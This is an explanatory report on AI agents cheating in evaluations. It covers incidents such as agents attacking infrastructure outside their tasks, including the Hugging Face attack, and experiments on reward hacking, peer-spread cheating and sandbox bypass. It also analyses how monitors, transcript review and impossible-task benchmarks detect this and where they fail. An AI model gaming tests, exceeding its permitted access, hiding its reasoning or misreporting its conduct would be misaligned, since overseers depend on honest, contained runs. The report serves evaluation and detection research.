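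### Tasks with no solution

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved in OpenAI's internal tests despite many attempts. These unsolved tasks make up 22% of the benchmark, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board in July came from this group. That is 4.2 times the expected share if solvability made no difference.

Agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as a given task that some model had solved. If they discussed *N* tasks in all, the chance was 0.93*N*/198 for each unsolved task and 0.07*N*/700 for each of the others. If OpenAI counted each task once, agents discussed at most about 15 of the 700 solved tasks.

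This is only a correlation, though a strong one. The agents didn't choose their tasks, so it can't be explained by cheating-prone agents picking the hard ones. But an unsolved task also keeps an agent working longer, which gives it more time to find the board. An unsolved task also isn't necessarily impossible. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's designers that 30–40% of the targets, or about 270 to 360 tasks, can't be exploited through the intended vulnerability. That is well above 198. Both numbers could be right if models captured some flags by other routes, since OpenAI's scorer accepted any correct flag.

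There is also some experimental evidence that having no acceptable way to finish a task causes some models to cheat. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something unintended. In three of them, the model couldn't complete the work honestly. Two used coding problems with one wrong test, and the third was a data-entry job in which one of the task files was blank. The researchers compared runs with and without an instruction that let the model skip or abandon what it couldn't do. With the instruction, nearly every model invented an answer for the blank file in fewer than 3% of runs, and Grok 4 did so in 7%. Cheating fell less in the coding settings. Across all three settings, OpenAI's and xAI's models cheated much less with the instruction than without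 it, while the other models cheated about as often or slightly more.

Agents sometimes leave the intended route even when a task has an honest solution. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that had one. In one task, the agent had to pick out certain entries from a server log, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 found a file with the answers and copied them in two steps. Cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions.

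### More reasoning

OpenAI gave its ExploitGym agents different allowances for reasoning, some far larger than its products offer. The larger the allowance, the more likely an agent was to join the message board. Because OpenAI set the allowances, this is better evidence than a comparison of agents that happened to reason for different lengths of time. Longer reasoning may make an agent more likely to argue itself into cheating, or it may simply give the agent more time to come across the board.

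Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested reasoning effort on much shorter tasks. All six models cheated more at high effort than at low effort, but for three the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced cheating. The two Claude models cheated as much or more with no reasoning as they did at high effort, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning itself causes cheating. Extra time may therefore explain more of OpenAI's result than extra reasoning does, though these settings were very different from a hacking task that lasts for days.

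### What training rewarded

OpenAI also reviewed the reasoning its models had produced during reinforcement learning. In one of the training runs behind the experimental model that led the Hugging Face attack, agents probed infrastructure outside their tasks more often as training went on, and this sometimes earned a reward. One agent had to make a post on a simulated social media site show a particular time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent discovered that its browser had full control of the computer, changed the time that way, and got credit. Another agent had to recreate a hidden program by testing how it responded to inputs. The agent instead broke into the place where the program was stored, copied it, and was also rewarded.

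OpenAI unintentionally set some impossible tasks in training. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files in Google Drive, but it had no internet access, so it tried to attack Artifactory to get online. OpenAI says unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors make it difficult to ensure that every training problem can be solved as intended.

Rewarding shortcuts during training is a plausible cause, since rewarding a behaviour normally makes it more common. But the rise in probing over a training run doesn't prove this, because models also become more capable during training and may probe more simply because they are better at it. A cleaner test would be to train the same model twice, once with the rewarded shortcuts removed. The trend also depends on what is counted. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed at roughly the same rate during the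 run, but serious cases, such as passing data to another agent, rose sharply.

Comparisons between related models support the same conclusion. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested four open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. All four cheated more afterward, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others, as one would expect if the models had learned shortcuts from coding problems. However, before the training, some models couldn't get far enough in the complicated settings to cheat, so part of the increase comes from greater ability.

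Thaman found that DeepSeek-V3 cheated in 0.6% of attempts and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. The two models share an architecture and initial training, but their later training differed entirely, so Thaman calls the comparison observational. Based on the sample sizes, the rates seem to correspond to 1 and 25 cases in 180 attempts each, so the lower rate is very uncertain.

The link between training and the Hugging Face attack still rests on OpenAI's own account. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks outside investigators should establish, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. METR's investigation of the attack didn't cover that question.

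### How the instructions are worded

Early in 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, asked models to beat a very strong chess program and gave them access to the files that ran the game. Some reasoning models, including o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, tampered with the game instead of playing it out. The prompt told them to win and didn't forbid editing files, and a programmer testing the software might edit them innocently. Other researchers then varied the wording. Asking models not to cheat made tampering rarer, though o3 still sometimes tampered, and telling them to "win at all costs" made it more common in several models.

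The wording of the prompt can also change what a model does instead of playing. *Winning at All Cost* (2025) tested models at noughts and crosses against a program that plays perfectly. When models cheated, they most often edited the file that stored the board. When the prompt told them not to lose, they frequently left the game, which satisfies the instruction but isn't what someone setting up a game would want.

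METR's 2025 tests of o3 are better evidence that a model may cheat even when told not to. In one task from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the agent has to speed up a program that trains a model. The scorer measures the time and checks that the result closely matches a reference copy, so an agent can cheat by skipping the training and submitting the reference copy. According to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, METR found that o3 cheated on this task in almost every run and that changing the prompt hardly reduced the cheating.

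A newsletter article, *Every Major Agent Benchmark Just Got Hacked. Here’s What Still Holds Up*, puts o3's cheating rate across RE-Bench at 30% (39 of 128 runs) and claims that it rose to 70–95% when the prompt forbade cheating. There was probably no real increase, because the 30% is an average over all the tasks, while the higher figures probably come from tasks on which o3 already cheated nearly every time. The prohibition may even have reduced cheating slightly. The Decoder reports that o3 cheated in only 1–2% of cases in METR's broader tests before the model's release, so the choice of task can affect the cheating rate far more than the wording of the prompt.

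The replication included several other prompts. With the original wording, an AI judge found that o3 cheated in 10 of 10 runs. Adding a sentence that banned copying the reference model made no difference, and neither did a full rewrite of the instructions that included the same ban. A warning that any attempt to cheat would lead to disqualification cut the number to 3 of 10. The judge was only lightly tested, but that drop is too large to be chance. o3 probably already knew that copying wasn't allowed, whereas the warning gave it a reason to expect no benefit from cheating. Presenting the task as a casual request from a colleague brought the cheating back.

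Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had more success when they told models not to use the specific shortcut in each setting. Cheating fell for every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose rate was already low. In a sales setting, where a model could reach its quota by recording invalid sales, cheating fell almost to zero. It again fell less in the coding settings.

OpenAI reports the largest effect. After the attack, it built a test of how often models attack infrastructure outside their task during ExploitGym runs. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than a hundredth of its original level when OpenAI replaced its short research prompts with the harness and system prompt (a developer's standing instructions) from one of its products. OpenAI changed both at once, so the result doesn't show how much the prompt's wording contributed. OpenAI calls the product ChatGPT in one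 passage and Codex, its coding tool, in another.

All of these are experiments, so they show that instructions affect behaviour, but the size of the effect ranges from nothing to a hundredfold. Agents can also disobey a clear rule, as they did in the July runs, where they understood the instruction to use only the supplied vulnerability.

### The example of other agents

Those agents may also have influenced one another. In the message board's busiest period, nearly every agent on it joined the attack, but METR couldn't rerun events without the board to see what each would have done alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this kind of influence directly in 17 experiments, fixing the design and analysis of each in advance.

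The agents worked on programming problems from ImpossibleBench, each with one faulty test that every correct solution fails. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told the agent to write ABORT and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass. Some agents could also read a record of what their teammates had submitted. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and the results below come from several of them.

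| What the agent was shown | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| A sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 96% |
| The same cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The sentence about acceptance caused the first cheats, and being in a team apparently had no effect by itself. Vaid describes cheating as emerging spontaneously in teams, because 33% of agents who had read the sentence cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. But without the sentence, only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated, about the same rate as agents working alone.

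A teammate's cheat seems to influence an agent in two ways. It may act as permission, which would explain why changing only the label on identical code changed how many agents copied it. It also shows the agent a method that works when every honest solution has failed, which would explain why a third of agents still cheated after seeing a cheat that was nearly always marked as rejected. In another experiment, anonymous cheating code raised the cheating rate among lone agents from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, and presenting it as a teammate's accepted work made no further difference.

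Seeing honest teammates fail can also lead agents to cheat. When the record showed six honest teammates whose code had failed the faulty test, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none when it was empty. This is also evidence that signs of an impossible task push agents towards cheating, even when nobody has shown them how.

The effects on later work were weaker. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

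Vaid also placed a single cheating agent in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours. On one programming problem, the share of cheaters among the other agents grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On a second problem, which made up a third of the experiment, no agent copied the cheat, so agents don't always copy a cheat they can see.

Models also differed greatly. Including one accepted cheat in the record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 was given the same kind of record 84 times and reported the faulty test every time.

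These experiments make it more plausible that the message board helped cause the Hugging Face attack, but writing code to fit a bad test is a much smaller step than breaking into a company. Most of the attackers also did not mention their peers as a reason. Of the 100 agents whose motives METR classified, only 21 expressed a wish to help other agents and 25 cited an assignment from one. However, an agent's stated reasons may leave out some of what influenced it.

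### The test, the training or the model's values

OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from peers. On this view, much of the fault lies in the test, and Thaman's results give some support to that. Restricting access to files and similar changes to the environment cut cheating by 87.7%, a drop of 5.7 percentage points, and the models solved just as many tasks. After Thaman removed the file of answers from the server-log task, o3 solved it honestly.

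Test design can't explain why models behave so differently in the same test. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna had the same faulty problems, the same rule and the same option to abort. Differences in training are the obvious explanation, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues conclude that the problem arises from reinforcement learning for reasoning. But their results suggest it isn't inevitable, since the Claude models they tested were also reasoning models and had the lowest rates.

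A third view is that models that cheat know what people want but care too little about it. The July agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task. According to the newsletter, METR asked o3 ten times whether its actions matched the task designer's intent, and o3 answered no every time. Thaman found an explicit justification in 72% of cheating episodes, but many of these justifications presented the shortcut as ordinary problem-solving, which could be an excuse or an honest misreading of the task.

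One sentence about acceptance raised Luna's rate from about 6% to 44%, so if these are values, they are unusually sensitive to wording. Such a model may instead give rules some weight, but not enough to outweigh a strong sign that breaking them will work. The low weight would then come mainly from training, and the sign from the test.

The three views lead to different remedies. Repairing the test solves most of the problem for an evaluator who wants a reliable capability score. It isn't enough for a company that uses the agent, because customers also ask for things that can't be done, and nobody checks their requests first. How the model behaves when it gets stuck matters more to that company than how often the evaluator's tasks make it stuck.

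### Checking tasks and stating rules

The best proof that a task is solvable is a solution that works with the same tools, permissions and network the agent will have. A sound task can become impossible if a file is out of reach or a container fails to start, as happened in a test of o1-preview. Human review isn't enough on its own, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed.

Repeated failure can't prove that a task with no known solution is impossible. If a model has probability *p* of solving a task on each attempt, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Even a model that succeeds 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 100 times in a row. Removing all 198 unsolved tasks from ExploitGym would therefore probably discard some that a better model could solve, and a capability test needs hard tasks to measure progress. Evaluators who keep these tasks need to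 expect some agents to look for a route outside the intended one, and to contain the runs accordingly.

The data-entry results show that an acceptable way to stop helps, but Vaid's agents had one and most still cheated after seeing a cheat marked as accepted. What agents learn about scoring also matters. After an honest agent's warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and giving any warning about a faulty test before the label is applied.

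Stating the rules takes little effort and usually helps, as it did in AISI's replays and in some of the tests of overeager coding agents. But a designer can forbid a specific shortcut only after thinking of it, so Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect prohibitions to work less well in real use. A broader instruction to stay within the task covers more shortcuts, and OpenAI's product prompts contain a similar instruction. Running the July tests without cyber classifiers did not justify leaving out instructions to stay in bounds, because a model can attack its assigned target at full strength without touching anyone else's computers.

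## Detecting actions the test did not provide for

Clear rules make cheating rarer but don't end it, so evaluators also have to look for it after the run. The scorer can't detect cheating if the part of the run it receives looks normal. Evaluators can read the transcript themselves, have a language model search it, question the agent or study its written reasoning. They can also build tasks that an agent can pass only by departing from its instructions.

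### Reading transcripts by hand

A person who knows the task can notice an action that nobody predicted, so evaluators check the other methods against human reading of the transcripts. But there are far too many pages for people to read them all. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes thousands of transcripts, each dozens of pages long. Toby D. (2026), in *Transect*, puts the longest transcripts at hundreds of pages.

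A random sample of transcripts can miss cheating, because cheating is often rare. If agents cheat in 0.3% of runs, someone who reads 100 random transcripts has a 74% chance of seeing no cheating. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at AISI, CAISI, METR and elsewhere, suggests picking transcripts that look odd, such as a success in very few steps or a model that solves hard tasks but fails easy ones. An agent that downloaded the repaired library program would probably stand out in this way.

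Another warning sign is a suspiciously high score. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how staff inspected unusually high-scoring RE-Bench runs, then read every o3 run in the three groups of tasks where they had found cheating. They found far more cases by reading every run, because many attempts to cheat had failed and left the score low. On HCAST, another set of METR's tasks, scores can't exceed 1, so METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet search the runs instead.

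METR tried both methods on the same set of runs by an older Claude model. The score check found three cases, and the language model found four, including two of those three. If the language model catches two-thirds of all cases, the total would be about six. People had found five. The estimate is based on very few cases, and it is too low if both methods tend to miss the same ones.

### CAISI's search of its past transcripts

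CAISI had too many old transcripts to read, so it built a search tool. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains that several language models review each transcript separately, given the task's score, its intended solution and a rubric. The rubric lists the known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what counts and what doesn't, and includes an "other" category. Each model rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI counts a case if the average is at least 5.

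CAISI started with deliberately oversensitive reviewers, which flagged actions such as any internet search, and narrowed the rubric as people rejected false alarms. The reviewers also became more reliable when they were given the intended solution. Clearer rules in the agents' prompts reduced false alarms too, probably because it is hard to judge whether an agent broke a vague rule.

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Category | Share of runs that passed by cheating |
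|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found flags or walkthroughs online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up later versions of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or fitted the code to the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Crashed the server without using the named vulnerability | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

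Hamin and Edelman present these figures as lower bounds. People confirmed every successful case, which removed the false alarms, but the tool may have missed others.

These averages combine models with very different rates. On SWE-bench Verified, five models attempted 498 tasks once each, so 0.2% of runs is five runs. All five were by o4-mini, so its rate was about 1%. The CVE-Bench figure depends more on the tasks. According to CAISI, there were only 15, and several models exploited the same loopholes in a few of them. Repairing those tasks would probably remove much of the 4.8%, but it wouldn't change how o4-mini responds to a failing test.

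The table also leaves out failed attempts. CAISI checked 14 models for flag guessing on Cybench. All of them tried it at least once, some in most of their attempts, and no guess was right.

Transcripts can also reveal faults in the test that make good agents fail. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, looked for tasks in τ-bench's airline section that almost no agent passed, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. Language models compared the transcripts with the reference answers, and people checked the results. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Without those tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent passed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The increase is mostly the arithmetic result of removing tasks that agents had hardly ever passed, but it does show how much of the low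 score came from faulty tasks.

### AISI's study of five models

In July 2026, AISI published a study that counted attempts to cheat on its hacking tests, whether or not they succeeded. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. A language model acting as a monitor read each run's reasoning and actions, and labelled both the whole run and its individual steps. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much it missed by testing it on cheating that people had already found. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates.

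| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4's rate comes from 67 of 475 runs. If the other models had about as many runs, chance could explain the differences among the three OpenAI models, but probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and thinks the details of a model's training matter more.

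Agents commonly searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target (including the one they were running on) and probed the evaluation software for the answer. Some tried several methods in one run. The OpenAI models mostly searched the internet or attacked other systems, while the Claude models tended to bypass sandbox restrictions.

In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible. The agent wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems. An alert like this requires someone to define a boundary and monitor it, but not to predict how an agent will cheat.

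AISI also calls its rates lower bounds, but on weaker grounds than CAISI. It says it tuned the monitor to reduce false alarms, but does not say that people confirmed every flagged run. Any remaining false alarms would raise the rates.

### How a monitor's mistakes distort a rate

To measure such mistakes, METR (2025) assembled MALT, a collection of 10,919 labelled transcripts from 21 models. The best monitors caught 80–90% of the runs with reward hacking or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) while wrongly flagging 5% of the harmless ones.

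Suppose an evaluator uses a monitor that catches 80% of cheating runs and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. In 1,000 runs, the number it catches and the number it wrongly flags both depend on how common cheating is.

| | If 20 runs involve cheating | If 400 runs involve cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating runs flagged | 16 | 320 |
| Honest runs flagged | 49 | 30 |
| All runs flagged | 65 | 350 |
| Rate the monitor reports | 6.5% | 35% |
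| True rate | 2% | 40% |

When cheating is rare, false alarms outnumber real cases and the reported rate is more than three times too high. When it is common, the missed cases matter more and the rate is too low. *p*, the reported rate, equals *sπ* + *f*(1 − *π*), where *π* is the true rate, *s* is the share of cheating runs that the monitor catches and *f* is the share of honest runs that it flags. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives an equivalent formula and solves it for the true rate, which in this notation is

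*π* = (*p* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

In the first case, this gives (0.065 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02, the correct answer.

The correction works only if the evaluator knows the monitor's error rates accurately. The estimate would be 3.3% if the evaluator believed that *f* was 4%, and 0.7% if the evaluator believed it was 6%. The result becomes unstable when a monitor does not flag cheating runs much more often than honest ones (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026).

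AISI's rates would also change after such a correction. If its monitor made the same mistakes as the one in the example, GPT-5.4's true rate would be about 12% and Mythos Preview's about 4%. If the monitor raised no false alarms but caught only half the cheating, the rates would be about 28% and 16%. GPT-5.4's rate is higher in both cases, but it is about three times Mythos Preview's in the first and less than twice in the second.

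People can remove the false alarms by reading all 65 flagged runs. They would confirm 16 and report a rate of 1.6%, which is a valid lower bound. The four missed runs are much harder to find because they are among the 935 that the monitor didn't flag. Dubois and colleagues recommend reading a sample of those too, but a random sample of 100 would miss all four nearly two-thirds of the time.

Which detection errors matter most depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an evaluator who wants to know whether an agent ever deletes a database should mainly avoid misses, since people can easily check a few false alarms. An evaluator who wants to compare how often two models do this has to control both kinds of error.

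A reported rate of zero can be weak evidence that a system stayed within the permitted actions. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge of agents that handle customer transactions. The judge caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of problem, and in one case reported none. The paper concludes that a zero from such a judge puts no limit on the true rate, which is slightly too strong. If a monitor caught a fifth of all cheating, no flags in 1,000 runs would make a true rate above about 1.5% unlikely. But evaluators measure that fifth on known kinds of problem, and the monitor may catch none of a new kind. METR (2026) adds that if future models show much less misconduct, they may have learned to avoid detection.

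### Asking the agent and reading its reasoning

Asking the agent what it did doesn't require a list of shortcuts, but it doesn't work reliably. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, the models didn't consistently mention their attempts to cheat. They described the conduct as wrong less than half the time.

o3 consistently admitted to METR that one of its plans went against the user's intention, but on some other tasks it reliably said its cheating was what the user wanted. The two organisations asked different questions. AISI's required the model to pick out its own violation, while METR's required the evaluator to have found it already. A direct question can therefore show what a model thinks of an action, but it's a poor way to discover one.

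Written reasoning also fails to reveal some violations. Claude Opus 4.7 decides how much reasoning to write, and The Decoder reports that it wrote none in 87% of the cases where it cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the violation in 40% of cases. Even when the reasoning mentions the rules, the agent may still break them. GPT-5.6 Sol once questioned whether a particular interface was allowed, then took a different prohibited action.

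An earlier trial was more encouraging. METR wrote instructions for a language model to look for reward hacking in reasoning, and OpenAI ran the model on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3. OpenAI then gave METR the 15 most suspicious examples and 10 random ones from the rest. METR confirmed that the reasoning in the most suspicious examples was about reward hacking, but ten random examples are too few to estimate how many cases the search missed.

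Evaluators may not need to see an agent's reasoning to detect actions the test did not provide for. In the MALT tests, METR found that access to reasoning made little difference to catching reward hacking but was essential for catching sandbagging. METR suspects this is because a hack has to appear in the agent's code or commands, while an agent that holds back may leave no trace in its output. Actions the test did not provide for are also mostly visible in the agent's code or commands, provided the record is complete. That isn't guaranteed when agents can alter the record, as some did in OpenAI's July runs. The reasoning is more useful for working out why an agent acted as it did.

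### Tasks that an honest agent cannot pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoid having to interpret a transcript by altering the tests for coding problems so that they contradict the instructions. In the library example, the instructions say that an early book is zero days late, but an altered test might require the answer 1. A program that follows the instructions fails, so an agent that passes has prioritized the test over the instructions. The evaluator can detect this without predicting how the agent will pass.

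Each problem has two altered versions. In one, a single expected answer is wrong. The other keeps the correct test and adds a second test that requires a different answer to the same question. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the changes for 103 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks from SWE-bench. For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded any change that let the original human fix or the unrepaired program pass.

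Agents could see and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. Their instructions were not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests had one wrong answer, but only 2.9% of the contest problems with the same flaw. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%.

The set-up had a large effect on some of these rates. In this table, all the tests are contradictory.

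| Change | Effect on the cheating rate |
|---|---|
| Strict instead of loose prompt, contest problems | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1%, and o3 from over 85% to 33% |
| Strict instead of loose prompt, SWE-bench | GPT-5 fell from 66% to 54%, and Opus 4.1 from 55% to 50% |
| A way to stop and call for a person, SWE-bench | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%, and o3 from 49% to 12%; Opus 4.1 changed much less |

Hiding the tests cut the cheating rate on SWE-bench to nearly zero, but also made agents worse at the original tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided that drop in performance and worked best on models such as Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing the tests. It didn't stop other methods, such as writing a special case for the tested values, and GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods.

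Zhong and colleagues treat every pass as cheating, which is fair under the strict prompt. It is less fair under the loosest one, where agents had to follow the specification and also pass all the tests, which was impossible. A programmer in that position might reasonably assume that the tests show what the client wants more exactly than the specification does. The few agents that passed hidden tests also seem mostly to have written code that would accept a range of answers, perhaps out of caution.

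Models cheated more on tasks that were easier in their original form, but Thaman found that models cheated more on harder versions of solvable tasks. Both results may hold, because an agent that finds the real work easy reaches the faulty test sooner and has more time to get past it.

Because the passes are already known to be cheating, evaluators can also use them to test monitors. As monitors, two Claude models caught 86–89% of the cheating on contest problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench, where the changes are more complex. The SWE-bench rates are well below what METR found on MALT, so an evaluator can't assume that a monitor's error rates will be the same on a new benchmark.

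Vaid did not find high rates on these problems with Claude Opus 5.5, or with GPT-5.6 Luna when it saw only the task. However, the method detects only passes. An agent that attacked another computer in a failed attempt to get past the faulty test would get the same score as one that stopped and reported the problem.

### Why a list of known shortcuts is not enough

A scorer misses actions the test did not provide for because it checks only the results its designer chose. A monitor with a list of known shortcuts has the same weakness, because its designer has to think of each shortcut first. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.6 a case in which an agent looked up the fix in a project's Git history. The model called this "a routine investigation step" and recognised the problem only after reading a report that described the loophole.

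A monitor can also agree almost perfectly with human labels and still miss a kind of behaviour. Dubois and colleagues built a refusal monitor that matched human labels on 99% of the validation runs. That agreement showed only that the monitor applied the definition of refusal well, and the definition didn't mention models giving up while claiming that the task was impossible. Dubois and colleagues noticed some models doing this when they reviewed the results.

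Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that using a language model to check transcripts just moves the problem to the checking model. They reply that looking for a specific behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than carrying out a long task. This is a good reason to trust a monitor on a precise question, such as whether an exploit used the supplied vulnerability, which ExploitGym's judge determined very accurately. But it doesn't help detect behaviour that nobody has thought to ask about.

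CAISI's "other" category helps a little, although the reviewer still has to realise that something is wrong. Flagging every success that differs from the intended solution is more thorough, but it also flags every sound repair that nobody foresaw, and it can't work on a test such as Zero Energy, which has no reference solution.

Zhong and colleagues instead look for behaviour that is unusually common in one group of runs, such as those of a particular model. Their tool, Hodoscope, has a language model describe each action in general terms, so that the same action in two different programs gets a similar description. It places similar actions close together on a map and highlights areas where one group has many more actions than the others. A person looks at examples from those areas and decides whether anything is wrong.

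On Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from a project, the map showed that MiniMax-M2.5 used the version history unusually often. The designers had left the original code there, and the model was copying it. After they removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 points each. All the scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, so the benchmark probably has 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 lost five tasks and the others lost two each, a difference that could partly be chance.

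Once people have recognised a new shortcut, they can describe it to an ordinary monitor. Adding examples found with Hodoscope improved some weaker monitors on ImpossibleBench. But the comparison needs a group that behaves differently, so it would not reveal copying from the history if every model did it equally often. The tool could also overlook a serious act that happens only once, such as the attack on AISI's systems, because a few actions in one run hardly change a group's overall pattern.

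## Scoring a run that left the intended route

Even when evaluators agree that an agent left the intended route, they must decide whether to count the run as a failure, count it as a success, discard it, or report it separately. For some recent models, this decision changes the final score more than anything else in the analysis.

### Ten runs and three scores

Suppose an agent attempts the library repair ten times. In three runs it repairs the `days_late` function and passes. In four it downloads the corrected program and passes. In the other three it tries to repair the function and fails.

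| What happens to the four downloads | Score | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 3 of 10, or 30% | How often the agent passes by the intended route while a shortcut is open |
| Count as successes | 7 of 10, or 70% | How often it passes by any route in this particular environment |
| Discard | 3 of 6, or 50% | How often it passes in the runs where it takes no shortcut |
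| Report separately | 3 clean passes, 4 downloads, 3 failures | Nothing by itself, but readers can work out the other three |

If the downloads count as failures, the score doesn't measure what the agent could have done without them. If the designer blocked the download, the agent might repair the function in all four of those runs or in none, so its score could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Counting the downloads as successes gives a score of 70%, but this hides the fault in the test, and the score may fall once someone closes the loophole.

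Discarding the four runs assumes that the agent would otherwise have passed them at the same rate as the other six, or two of the four. That is reasonable if the agent takes shortcuts at random. If it downloads the answer mainly when it is stuck, 50% is too high. The evaluator also needs a rule for shortcuts that don't work. If one of the three failed runs included an unsuccessful attempt to download the program, and the evaluator discarded that run as well, the failed attempt would improve the agent's score to 3 of 5, or 60%.

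Rerunning the test with the loophole closed replaces these guesses with a measurement. When Cursor did this with Claude Opus 4.8, the new score was much closer to the one that counted copied fixes as successes than to the one that would have counted them as failures. But a rerun takes time, may remove legitimate help along with the shortcut, and doesn't work if the model finds another loophole.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

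The scoring decision has had its largest known effect on METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this metric to compare models of very different ability. A model's 50% time horizon is the time humans take to do tasks that the model has a predicted 50% chance of completing. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works.

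METR first sets a length for each task. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest, it uses estimates. The agent then attempts each task, currently six times according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR scores every run as a pass or a failure, using a threshold based on human performance for tasks that give a continuous score.

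Kwa and colleagues fit a curve to these results:

*p* = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here *p* is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* is the steepness of the curve. When *t* equals *h*, the part inside the brackets is zero, so *p* is 50%. Equivalently, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, or the odds of success, is (*h*/*t*)^*β*. If *h* is 4 hours and *β* is 1, the odds of success on a one-hour task are 4 to 1, or 80%, and on a 16-hour task they are 1 to 4, or 20%.

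A program finds the *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Similar tasks form a family, and each task in a family of *n* has a weight of 1/√*n* so that large families don't dominate. To get a confidence interval, METR repeatedly resamples families, tasks and runs from its data and fits the curve to each sample.

### Why a few long tasks matter so much

The curve makes the score very sensitive to the longest tasks. If a hypothetical agent passes 90% of one-hour tasks, and the ten runs in the example above were its attempts at 16-hour tasks, only one curve of this form matches both pass rates.

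| Treatment of the four shortcuts | Pass rate on 16-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 30% | 7.4 hours |
| Discard | 50% | 16 hours |
| Count as successes | 70% | 91 hours |

The pass rate rises by 20 percentage points each time, but the horizon first doubles and then increases almost sixfold. Once the agent passes more than half of the longest tasks, the curve stays above 50% throughout the data, so the horizon is an extrapolation that depends on how gently the curve slopes.

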